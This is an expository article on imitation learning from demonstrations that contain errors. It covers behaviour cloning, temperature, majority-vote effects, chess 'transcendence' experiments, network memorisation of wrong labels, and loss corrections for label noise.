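# Imitation learning from demonstrations that are mostly correct but partly wrong

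## How machines learn from demonstrations, and the ways demonstrations go wrong

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying recorded demonstrations, usually by a person. Engineers first used it to steer a vehicle in the late 1980s, and have since used it to control robot arms and play video games. Much of the training of language models also fits this description, with human-written text in place of the recordings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give the usual reason for the method, which is that many tasks, such as grasping an object, are simple to demonstrate but hard to capture in a numerical score that would produce the desired behavior.

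The drawback is that the recordings also contain people's mistakes. Sometimes training averages these out, but sometimes the machine copies them or makes them even more often than the people did. The outcome depends more on where the mistakes occur than on how many there are.

### States, actions and policies

A demonstration is a recording of a person, the demonstrator, doing a task. It consists of a sequence of situations, called states, and the action the demonstrator took in each. For a car, the state might be the camera images and the current speed, and the action might be a setting of the wheel and pedals. For the air-hockey robot in Sagheb and Losey's *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), the state is the position of the arm's joints, the pose of the arm's end and an image of the table, and the action is a joint velocity. The horizon, written H, is the number of decisions in one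 run of the task. A car that makes ten decisions a second has a horizon of 6,000 on a ten-minute trip.

The learner has to find a policy, a rule that gives a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. The policy is now usually a neural network. Theorists also assume a reward, a score for how well each run went, but the learner never observes it, and they use it only to judge the policy afterwards. Foster and colleagues measure how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's. They do not assume that the demonstrator performs well, so a policy that perfectly copies a mediocre driver has a shortfall of zero.

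### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is the simplest and most widely used method for learning from recordings. It treats imitation as a prediction problem. The engineer splits the demonstrations into pairs, each containing a state and the action that followed. The network takes a state as input and outputs a probability for every possible action. A loss function compares these probabilities with the recorded action, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. This process repeats over the whole data set many times.

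The usual choice is the log loss. With n demonstrations of H steps each, the learner looks for the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} -\log \pi\big(a_h^{(i)} \mid s_h^{(i)}\big),$$

which is the total, over all recorded decisions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action. If the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, the cost is about 0.1. At 0.5 the cost is 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Near-zero probabilities are therefore very expensive for anything that turns up regularly in the data.

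Suppose the recordings contain ten states whose camera images differ but which the network treats alike, and the driver brakes in eight of them and coasts in two. If the network gives braking the probability p, the loss from these ten decisions is −8 log p − 2 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8. So the log loss pushes the policy towards the frequencies in the data. A cruder loss, which Foster and colleagues describe as the most basic version of behaviour cloning, counts the decisions where the policy's single choice differs from the record. In this example, a policy that always brakes minimises it, just as it would if the driver had braked all ten times.

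Sagheb and Losey derive the log loss in a way that shows where mistakes enter. They want the learned policy to match an ideal one, the policy the human teacher is trying to convey. They compare the two using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Dropping a constant leaves the average of −log π(a* | s), where a* is the ideal action and the states are those the ideal policy would visit. Because nobody has a recording of the ideal policy, training uses the teacher's states and actions instead. This makes no difference if the teacher demonstrates perfectly, but otherwise the loss also draws the policy towards the teacher's errors, in proportion to how often they occur.

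### Temperature

A policy gives a probability for each action, and the car has to choose one action at a time. A setting called temperature controls how it chooses. At temperature T, the sampling procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and the car in the example brakes 80% of the time. At T = 0.5 it brakes about 94% of the time. As T approaches zero it always takes the most likely action, which engineers call acting greedily. Above T = 1 the probabilities become more even, and at T = 4 the car brakes only 59% of the time.

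The effect can be drastic over a long sequence of decisions. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to school mathematics problems from one small language model at two temperatures. The model solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4.

### Offline and online imitation

Everything so far assumes offline imitation, in which the learner gets a fixed set of recorded demonstrations and cannot ask about them. In online imitation, the machine acts on its own current policy, and the demonstrator then gives the action they would have taken in each state the machine reached. The best-known online algorithm is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. After each round, DAgger adds the demonstrator's answers to the data, retrains the policy, and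 repeats the process.

A competent driver rarely drifts towards the verge, so recordings of competent driving contain few examples of how to get back from it. A machine that does drift may then go further astray, so that errors accumulate over the steps of a task. Asking the driver what to do in the states the machine reaches fills this gap, but someone has to be there to answer, which is costly and often impossible. Foster and colleagues note that offline learning remains the dominant practice. Demonstrators can also make mistakes when they answer questions. In the online setting that Sriraman and colleagues study, the answers come from the same error-prone expert as the recordings.

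### The standard model of a noisy demonstrator

To reason about mistakes one needs a model of how they arise. The common one, in the form Sriraman and colleagues use, starts from a clean expert π\*, the error-free policy that the learner should match. The data come from a noisy expert:

$$\pi^*_{\eta}(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s).$$

At every decision, in effect, the demonstrator tosses a biased coin. With probability 1 − η the action comes from the clean expert. With probability η it comes from ν, an error distribution, which might be uniform over all actions or might favour particular ones. If ν never picks the right action, η is simply the share of recorded actions that are wrong, and "noise rate" will have that meaning from here on. (If ν picks evenly among five actions including the right one, a η of 10% yields only 8% wrong actions.)

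These errors happen in the driving itself, not just in the recording. The demonstrator takes the wrong action and the car moves in response, so the next recorded state results from the mistake.

Foster and colleagues compare the learner with whoever made the recordings, whereas Sriraman and colleagues compare it with the clean expert, who made none of them. This change matters as much as the formula. Behaviour cloning on its own guarantees only that the learner will be close to the noisy expert.

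Sriraman and colleagues call their corruption model idealised. It uses a single η for all states, so the chance of a wrong action can't exceed η in any state, although the error distribution ν may vary from one state to the next. If a driver gets stop signs wrong 80% of the time, η must be at least 0.8, and ν must pick the right action nearly everywhere else to keep the average error rate low. The model allows this, but η then gives almost no information about how often the driver errs overall.

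The model also assumes that each decision has an independent chance of being wrong. But a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds, while making ten decisions a second, may produce twenty wrong actions in a row. Sriraman and colleagues leave errors that affect a whole demonstration to future work, although one of their experiments already departs from the independence assumption. In a task of adding numbers step by step, once their noisy expert made one error, every later step was corrupted too. The formula also does not record who made each mistake, so a thousand errors by one person can look the same as one error each by a thousand people.

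For continuous actions such as steering, Sagheb and Losey write the recorded action as a = a\* + ε, where a\* is the ideal action and ε is an error whose distribution may depend on the state. This suits a hand that pulls the wheel slightly too far, and it doesn't require the errors to average out to zero. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) instead treats the data as a mixture of samples from an expert policy and a worse one. It assumes that the expert's share is more than half, which it describes as typical for learning from noisy data. But that assumption applies to the data set as a whole, so the expert's samples can still be a minority in a particular kind of state.

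### Slips, habits and shared errors

Driving past a stop sign without halting is a wrong action by law, and three quite different sorts of error can produce it.

A driver who normally stops may miss the sign while looking at a phone. This is an independent error, or slip, which occurs at random and is unrelated to other drivers' mistakes or to the same driver's mistakes on other days. InTrans' *Evaluating driver behavior at rural stop-controlled intersections* (2022), which reports on recordings from instrumented cars in six American states, found that drivers who repeatedly took their attention off the road were less likely to stop.

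Another driver approaches every quiet junction too fast and goes straight through. This error is systematic because it recurs in the same kind of state, but it is specific to one person. The InTrans analysis offers weak evidence of such habits. Drivers who were speeding on the approach were about twice as likely not to stop, but some may have done both on that occasion without doing either habitually.

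Following the same people for weeks gives better evidence. Barnwal, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections*, put cameras in the cars of 32 drivers around Omaha, Nebraska, 18 of whom had type 1 diabetes, and recorded them for four weeks. In one of their statistical models, fitted to 1,519 approaches to stop signs, stable differences between drivers accounted for an estimated 31% of the variation that age, sex, diabetes and sleep left unexplained, and differences between junctions for about 17%. The figure for drivers is fragile, though, because one person's habits can change it a lot in a small data set. In a separate model of the diabetic drivers alone, leaving out one person and two junctions cut the between-driver variance from 0.89 to 0.11.

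A rolling stop, in which the driver slows down and looks but doesn't halt, is a shared error wherever most demonstrators do it, because the wrong action is then the most common one in that kind of state. Barnwal and colleagues excluded approaches where other traffic affected the driver, and in the rest they counted 347 full stops, 1,036 rolling stops and 277 cases of no slowing at all. By their strict standard, which required a full stop to last two seconds, 79% were wrong. In the interviews with Tesla users in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one participant said of clear junctions that "almost everyone does rolling stops", and another called them natural and normal.

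How common the error is depends on where and how one counts. The *Driver Behavior Study*, by the cycling advocacy group Bicycle Colorado and a traffic camera maker, found that nearly 50% of drivers treated stop signs as yield signs at sites where residents had raised safety concerns. By that figure, the wrong action is almost the most common one. InsideEVs reported that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, citing the company's own data, claimed that only 0.5% of people actually stop.

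The answer also depends on how finely we divide the states. Among the 3,004 approaches that the reviewers in Omaha coded, drivers stopped fully in 681 of the 798 (85%) where a crossing vehicle affected them, but in 336 of the 1,653 (20%) where no crossing vehicle was present. The same people, at the same kind of sign, therefore acted correctly most of the time in the first kind of state but not in the second.

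### Wrong actions and slow ones

Some imperfect demonstrations contain no wrong actions in this sense. Sagheb and Losey distinguish errors, such as pressing the wrong joystick button, from suboptimal behaviour, such as taking a longer path to the goal. A driver who takes a longer route, or waits at a junction well after the road has cleared, still arrives safely and legally. Behaviour cloning will tend to reproduce the detour, which makes the machine slower but not dangerous.

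Detours can even be useful. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) tested its method, Cago, on a simulated task called Disassemble and got higher success rates from demonstrations with random actions mixed in than from the originals. It attributes this to the pauses and detours, which cover more of the situations that can arise in the task. The result does not carry over directly to behaviour cloning, because Cago does not try to imitate the demonstrator's actions. But it does show that grouping roundabout successes with failures as "bad data" may discard something useful.

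### A running example

The following sections return to one invented data set of 1,000 recorded driving decisions by many drivers. 100 of these decisions are wrong. Slow or roundabout driving does not count as wrong here.

| Kind of state | Decisions | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Everything else | 950 | 60 | about 6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Most drivers roll through the stop signs, at a rate close to the one in Omaha. The other 60 errors are slips that fall at random over the remaining 950 decisions. The example also assumes that every kind of state recurs often, so that the learner never has to rely on one or two recordings. The 950 decisions could, for instance, cover 19 kinds of state (following a lorry, merging, approaching a green light and so on) with 50 recordings each, about three of them wrong.

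The noise rate is 10% across the whole set, but it is higher at the stop signs and lower on the rest of the road. A policy that always takes its most likely action will make more errors than the drivers did at the stop signs and fewer elsewhere.

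## Why a learner can make fewer errors than the people it copies

Outside the stop signs, the drivers in the running example make 60 errors in 950 decisions. A policy that learned only from their recordings can make none, even though behaviour cloning just trains it to predict what the drivers did. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asks whether human performance is a ceiling for a machine that learns this way. It isn't if the mistakes are scattered and the policy takes its most likely action instead of sampling.

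Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use "transcendence" to mean that a learner earns a higher average reward than the best of its demonstrators. In *Transcendence*, they worked out when this happens and tested it on chess.

### The learned policy is an average

Suppose k people contribute equally to the recordings in every kind of state, and person i takes action a in state s with probability π_i(a | s). Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the log loss is smallest when the policy equals the mixture of all of them:

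$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

The network matches the frequencies in the pooled data, no matter who produced them. If one driver in ten forgets to signal half the time and the others always signal, the policy will fail to signal 5% of the time.

A policy that copies a mixture of demonstrators and samples at temperature 1 cannot beat the best demonstrator (Proposition 1 in *Transcendence*). Average reward is a weighted sum of the action probabilities, so the policy's reward is the mean of the demonstrators' rewards, and a mean can't exceed the largest number in it. If two drivers contribute equally to the data and get 4% and 12% of decisions wrong, the policy gets 8% wrong, which improves only on the worse driver.

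The proposition assumes that the demonstrators contribute equally. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with several of the same authors, drops that assumption. Suppose one driver knows motorways and another knows cities. Each is always right on familiar roads and right half the time on the others, so on an even mix of roads each scores 75%. If both do 90% of their recorded driving on the roads they know, then 90% of the motorway recordings come from the motorway driver and 90% of the city recordings come from the city driver. A policy trained on these recordings is right 95% of the time, even at temperature 1. For two demonstrators, Abreu and colleagues prove that a gain of this kind requires the better one in a given state to supply, on balance, more of the data there.

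### The most common action has to be the right one

A policy that always takes its likeliest action turns the mixture into a vote. An error in 30% of the recordings of some kind of state disappears, and an error in 70% of them happens every time. So a greedy policy is free of errors exactly when, in every kind of state s that it meets, the right action a\* is the most common one:

$$\bar\pi(a^* \mid s) > \bar\pi(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every wrong action } a.$$

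This condition does not involve the overall share of errors in the data. It can fail when only 10% of the data is wrong, as in the stop sign example, and can hold even when most of the data is wrong.

If there are only two possible actions, such as stopping and not stopping, the right one is the most common in the recordings only when fewer than half of the recorded actions in each kind of state are wrong. With more actions, the right one can be the most common with a smaller share, because the errors may be split among several wrong actions. For example, if there are five possible actions and the errors are spread evenly over the four wrong ones, the right action is the most common as long as fewer than 80% of the recorded actions are wrong. If the errors are all the same wrong action, the limit is again 50%.

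Proposition 3 in *Transcendence* covers the case most favorable to the learner, a single demonstrator who picks uniformly at random with probability ρ and otherwise acts correctly. In a chess position with 20 legal moves, one of them best, and a ρ of 0.9, the best move gets 14.5% of the probability and each of the others gets 4.5%. This demonstrator is wrong more than 85% of the time, yet a greedy policy that learned from enough of their games would always play the best move. The temperature doesn't have to be exactly zero, because Proposition 2 shows that if the greedy policy beats the best demonstrator, so does every policy below some positive temperature.

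A greedy policy, which picks the most common action, can fail when several actions are right, because the correct demonstrations are divided among them. Suppose a box is lying in the road, and 30% of drivers pass it on the left, 30% pass it on the right and 40% hit it. Most of the drivers acted correctly, but the greedy policy hits the box.

A network can treat two situations as different kinds of state only if it can tell them apart. For example, a network that couldn't detect crossing traffic would pool the Omaha approaches with and without a crossing vehicle. Drivers made a full stop in only 41% of the pooled approaches. If we count everything short of a full stop as one action, the network's greedy policy would never stop, even in front of crossing vehicles, where the drivers usually did.

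### How many recordings the vote needs

With a finite number of recordings, bad luck can hand the vote to the wrong action. Consider two actions and n recordings of one kind of state, each of them wrong with probability η, independently of the rest. The expected share of wrong recordings is η. If η is below one half, the vote can fail only when the actual share exceeds the expected one by at least 1/2 − η. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, then gives

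$$P(\text{the vote fails}) \le \exp\!\big(-2n(\tfrac12-\eta)^2\big).$$

For a noise rate of 10% and 25 recordings, the bound is about 0.0003. For a noise rate of 40% and 100 recordings, it is 0.14, despite four times the data. The exact chances of failure, counting a tie as a failure, are lower than these bounds, at about one in six million in the first case and just under 3% in the second.

Turned around, the formula gives the number of recordings that are enough to keep the chance of failure below one in a thousand:

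| Noise rate in this kind of state | Recordings that suffice |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 30% | 87 |
| 40% | 346 |
| 45% | 1,382 |
| 49% | 34,539 |

The number of recordings a learner needs depends on how far the demonstrators' error rate is from one half. Above one half, extra recordings do harm, because they make the learner more certain to pick the wrong action.

In the running example, each of the 19 kinds of state outside the stop signs typically has about 47 recordings of the right action and three of wrong ones. By the same bound, the chance that wrong actions make up half or more of the recordings in any of the 19 kinds is less than one in ten million. A greedy policy therefore makes no errors in these states, while a policy that samples at temperature 1 still makes about 60. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 leaves about four errors, assuming two actions and exactly three wrong recordings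 in each kind of state.

This calculation treats the policy as a table that lists the majority action for each kind of state. A real network has to learn which states to group together, and if it trains for long enough, it may memorise individual wrong recordings instead of learning the majority action.

### People with different blind spots

The n in the bound is the number of independent choices, which may be far smaller than the number of recordings. If one driver supplies all 50 recordings of a junction and always takes it too fast, those recordings count as one vote. But habits can still cancel out if the data come from many people with different habits.

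In Proposition 4, Zhang and colleagues consider k demonstrators who each act perfectly in their own part of the state space and at random everywhere else. In any state, one demonstrator takes the right action and the others choose at random, so the right action is the most common. With ten demonstrators and 20 possible actions, the right action is chosen 14.5% of the time and each wrong one 4.5%. These percentages are the same as for the single demonstrator with a ρ of 0.9, and the learner cannot tell the two cases apart. The greedy policy acts correctly everywhere, so it beats every demonstrator when the test includes states from at least two of their areas.

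Abreu and colleagues tested a harsher version on facts. They wrote a large set of facts about fictional people and places and simulated 100 demonstrators, each of whom believed the correct version of only 20% of them. For each remaining fact, a demonstrator held a fixed false belief in which a random entity of the same type replaced the correct one, such as one country in place of another. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on ten million paragraphs by these demonstrators. The model's accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators' 20% at temperature 1 but exceeded 80% under greedy choice.

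The false beliefs in this experiment are systematic, since each simulated person repeats the same ones every time. They were harmless because different people held different ones. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 people agreed on the truth and the other 80 disagreed with each other. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrators, as one would expect if each person, rather than each paragraph, counts as one vote. The result depends on people's errors being independent, which the experiment guaranteed because the software drew each person's errors separately. Real people often share misconceptions, as the paper points out.

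### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Steering angles are continuous, so two drivers will almost never record exactly the same one, and counting votes for each angle makes no sense. What the policy learns instead depends on the loss function.

A policy that predicts steering angles is usually trained with squared error. If the recorded angles in some kind of state are a₁, …, aₙ, the single prediction u that minimises Σ(u − aᵢ)² is their mean. Averaging reduces random wobble in proportion to 1/√n. If the drivers' hands wobble with a standard deviation of 2°, the mean of 100 independent recordings is typically within about 0.2° of the right angle. The policy then steers more smoothly than any of the drivers, without a change in sampling temperature.

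Averaging doesn't remove a constant offset. If everyone holds the wheel 1° too far to the left, the mean is also 1° too far to the left, and more recordings only give a more precise estimate of the wrong angle. Other ways of summarising the recordings wouldn't help either, because the correct angle isn't at the centre of the data.

The mean is also sensitive to rare but large errors. Suppose nine drivers steer straight at 0° and the tenth jerks the wheel to 30°. A policy that outputs the mean, 3°, would drift to one side on a long straight road. Minimizing the absolute error, Σ|u − aᵢ|, gives the median instead, which here is 0°. As long as fewer than half of the recordings are bad, the median stays within the range of the good ones, much as the right action wins a two-way vote when more than half of the recordings show it.

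Averaging fails when there are two good answers. If half the drivers steer 10° left to avoid an obstacle and half steer 10° right, the mean is 0° and the policy drives into the obstacle, even though no driver made a mistake. The median is not much safer. With an even split, every angle between −10° and 10° gives the same total absolute error, including 0°. If 51 out of 100 drivers steer left, the median is also to the left, but it falls among the smallest left swerves.

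The remaining option is the mode, the most common value. An engineer can divide the range of steering angles into bins, train the policy with the log loss to predict the bin, and then choose the most likely one, so that the car commits to one side. But if the bins are too narrow, each contains so few recordings that chance determines which is most likely, and if they are too wide, they group different manoeuvres together. Using the log loss without bins doesn't necessarily help. If the network outputs a single bell curve of fixed width, minimising the log loss is the same as minimising squared error, and the car steers at the obstacle again.

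### Chess players under a rating cap

Chess is a good test of the theory because players have numerical ratings and there are huge archives of their games. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, whose archive for January to October 2023 holds about a billion games. They trained each network only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks read the games as text, one character at a time, without a picture of the board or the rules. They therefore sometimes output illegal moves, and a network lost the game if it made five illegal attempts in a row. To measure each network's strength, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and repeated this at sampling temperatures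 from 0.001 to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives a rating closer to 1450 for the network with the 1000 cap. That network therefore played about 450 to 500 points better than anyone whose games it was trained on. At temperature 1, neither network exceeded its cap, as expected from Proposition 1. The network with the 1500 cap didn't exceed it even at the lowest temperature.

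Some of the benefit of a low temperature might come from fewer illegal moves rather than better chess. To measure move quality, the researchers took positions from 100 games by the network with the 1000 cap and compared the move it made at temperature 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average gain of about two percentage points per move is small, but a game had about 38 such moves, and in some positions the gain was more than five points. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably for most of the game and then blunder, with different players blundering in different places.

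The theorems don't fit the experiment exactly. They assume that every demonstrator has a view on every state, but after about move 16 nearly every position in the archive is unique. Such a position has no majority move to learn, so the network can only combine what players did in positions that it represents as similar. The researchers plotted the network's internal representations and found that related positions sit close together, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

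Lowering the temperature of several existing language models also improved their answers on a reading-comprehension test. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how the people who wrote the models' training text would have scored.

### Why the gains stopped near 1500

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 network to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that the same relation doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. To test this, they measured the entropy of the moves played in common positions, which is higher when players choose more varied moves. Average entropy fell as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 and again to 1500.

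The measurement supports the account only weakly. It covers only positions that appeared more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, so it leaves out most of the middle game, where many games are decided. The trend rests on just three data sets, and better players might agree more anyway. Above all, entropy can be high even when there are no errors for a vote to remove, as when players choose among three equally good openings. The theory requires the best move to be the most common one, and the study did not measure how often that was true at each cap.

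A different explanation is that a network without search can play only up to a certain level, whoever it learns from. Strong players calculate what might follow each move, and a network that outputs a move in one pass may not be able to reproduce the moves they find this way.

The Maia project provides some evidence for this. Its team trained nine networks on Lichess games, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network plays the move it rates as most likely and does no search, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that every version played above the level of its training games. It compares the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out, although this version still makes many human-like blunders.

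Later ratings support this only at the lower end. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the 1100 version a rating of 1487 in blitz, a fast form of chess. In 2026, Lichess showed a blitz rating of 1686 for the 1900 version. The networks were thus only about 200 points apart, although their teachers were 800 apart. The 1100 version was rated far above its teachers, and the 1900 version far below its own. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a hobbyist's experiment with 20,552 chess puzzles, found even smaller differences. With a puzzle counted as solved if the first move was right, the 1100, 1500 and 1900 versions earned performance ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435. The versions chose the same move in most of the positions that the experiment's author had looked at beforehand.

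A lack of diversity among the teachers can explain why a learner fails to beat them, but not why the 1900 version ends up 200 points below them. Even identical players would produce a network of their own strength if the network copied them accurately. Part of the gap may come from the rating itself, since people choose which bots to play and can reuse a winning line against one that always answers the same way.

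The chess program Allie gives a cleaner comparison, because its developers could add search without changing what it had learned. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million Lichess games, giving it both players' ratings so that it could imitate a chosen level. They then had it play people online. When it imitated players rated around 2500 against opponents of that level, it performed at 2136 if it sampled its moves at temperature 1 and at 2260 if it always took the likeliest move. Taking the likeliest move, in effect a vote among the players it had learned from, added about 120 points but left Allie 240 short of the level it was imitating. When the developers let it look ahead in positions where a human would stop to think, using estimates also learned from human games, it reached 2528.

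In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network of 210 million parameters on a billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. Playing its most probable legal move without search, the network reached a rating of 1837. Further training on games by players rated 2200 and above raised this by 53 points to 1890. Both ratings come from matches against a deliberately weakened Stockfish and aren't comparable with Lichess ratings, so they don't show whether the network plays better or worse than the people it learned from.

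However, network size alone can't explain the limit. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took the three networks from *Transcendence* and a fourth of the same size, which had been trained on Lichess games with no rating cap. They trained copies of each further on the games of individual grandmasters and tested them against the weakest level of Stockfish. The copies did slightly better as the cap on the original network rose from 1000 to 1500, and much better when there had been no cap. A network of 50 million parameters that reads games as text can therefore play better than the capped ones did. The fourth network came from a separate project and differed in more than the cap, but the result suggests that the capped games themselves limited the other three.

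Both explanations probably contribute. Voting accounts well for the large gains from weak teachers, because their mistakes are frequent and varied. Stronger teachers make fewer mistakes for the vote to remove, and more of their advantage comes from calculation, which a network without search copies badly. Separating the two explanations at the 1500 cap would require adding search or a larger network while keeping the training games the same, which none of these studies did.

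## How neural networks fit wrong labels, and training methods that resist them

A majority vote needs many recordings of the same kind of state, but real states almost never repeat exactly. Two drives up to the same stop sign differ in light, speed and distance, so each camera image appears in the data only once. If the network treats every image as its own kind of state, each vote contains only one recorded action, and the network learns that action whether it was right or wrong.

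The log loss encourages this. In the earlier example of ten recorded decisions, a network that can tell the images apart gets a lower loss than one that treats them alike, because it can predict braking with near certainty in the eight images where the driver braked and coasting with near certainty in the other two. Fitting individual examples instead of a pattern they share is called memorisation. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the network already predicts the memorised error as the most likely action.

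The harm depends on how memorised examples affect decisions in new states. At one extreme, a policy copies the action from the single most similar recording. In the running example, about 6% of the recordings away from the stop signs are wrong, so this policy makes about 60 errors in 950 new decisions, as many as the drivers made. A policy that takes the majority action among the three most similar recordings makes about 11. A neural network falls somewhere in this range, and no setting directly controls where.

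### Fitting random labels

The main experiments on this question come from image classification, where a category label takes the place of the recorded action. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. A network with 1.6 million weights learned to reproduce every random label in the training data, but scored 9.78% on new images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also reached 100% on the training data, but scored 85.75% on new images. Perfect accuracy on the training data therefore does not show whether a network has learned a pattern or memorised noise.

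The result also held on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand categories, where a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

Mostly correct demonstrations resemble a milder version of the experiment, in which the researchers randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones. Their error rate on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels, and matched random guessing only when all the labels were random. So a network can memorise wrong labels and still apply the real pattern to other inputs, though less accurately than if the wrong labels weren't there.

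### Regular patterns come first

Networks fit some training examples sooner than others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image sets with random ones and tracked the networks during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the wrong ones.

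A likely reason is that correct examples reinforce each other. Every recording of a driver braking at a red light changes the network's weights in a similar way, so the changes add up. Random errors change the weights in different directions, so their effects largely cancel out, and the network has to fit each error separately later.

This suggests stopping training early, but an engineer needs some clean data to see when accuracy peaks. Early stopping can also lose correct responses to rare states, since the network may learn those late as well. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites research which found that high accuracy on new data requires some memorisation. An alternative is to slow memorisation with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Of the techniques that Arpit and colleagues compared, dropout was the most effective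 at this, and it did little harm to learning from real labels.

### Learning when most labels are wrong

With enough data, networks can tolerate far more noise than most demonstrations contain. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, still classified 91% of new images correctly. Because some random labels are right by chance, the right label made up 10.9% of the labels for each digit, slightly more than the 9.9% for each wrong label.

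They also tested errors that favour one wrong label, making that label more and more frequent while keeping 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the wrong label was almost as common as the right one. This is good evidence that the most-common-action condition applies to real networks as well as to tables of votes.

However, two features of the experiment made the task easier. First, the researchers kept all the correct labels and added wrong ones, whereas a careless driver replaces right actions with wrong ones. They found that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. Second, they mostly reused the same images, so a single image appeared with many different labels and the network had no single answer to memorise. A check with fresh images gave essentially the same results, but it started from 2,500 clean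 digits, and the other 57,500 MNIST training images are only enough for 23 noisy labels per clean one, not 100.

To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain networks reach the best possible accuracy in the limit of unlimited data, without any special treatment. This holds if errors fall evenly on all the wrong labels and the right label remains the most common.

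In recent work, researchers accept these findings but still disagree about how to explain them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats it as a puzzle that networks able to fit random labels perform so well on new data when the labels are true. The 2025 paper on continual learning reports that researchers don't agree on which parts of a network do the memorising. Engineers therefore can't yet calculate in advance how many errors a given network will memorise, and have relied on changing the training method instead.

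### Correcting the loss with a table of flips

If an engineer knows how often each right action turns into each wrong one, the loss can take this into account. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, put these probabilities in a table T, where the entry T_ij is the chance that the recording shows action j when action i was right. Their "forward" correction replaces the usual log loss for a recorded action ã with

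$$-\log \sum_{j} T_{j\tilde a}\,\pi(j \mid s).$$

The network still predicts the right action, but the loss first converts this into a prediction of the recorded action. Suppose again that the driver brakes in eight of ten similar states and coasts in two, and that the engineer knows that 20% of actions flip in each direction. If the network gives braking the probability p, the recorded action should be braking with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). This matches the observed 80% when p = 1, whereas training with the ordinary log loss would give p = 0.8.

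A second version, the "backward" correction, multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. In this example, the loss for a recording of braking becomes 4/3 of the loss for braking minus 1/3 of the loss for coasting. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on error-free data. But the multipliers grow quickly as the noise rate nears one half. At 49% they are 25.5 and −24.5, so a few recordings can dominate training. The forward version did better in the experiments by Patrini and colleagues.

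With the right table, this method can even correct an error that most drivers make. Suppose the engineer knows that drivers roll through 80% of the time when they should stop, and never stop when they should go. Then stopping is right in a state where 20% of drivers stop.

However, the table has only one row for stopping. It gives stop signs and red lights the same error rate because it assumes that flips depend on the right action and not on the state. The usual way of estimating the table makes this problem worse. For each action, it takes the flip rates from the network's predictions in a state where that action is certainly right. For stopping, that state might be a red light, which drivers ignore perhaps 2% of the time. A table based on red lights would leave the probability of stopping at a stop sign at about 20%, the same as with no correction.

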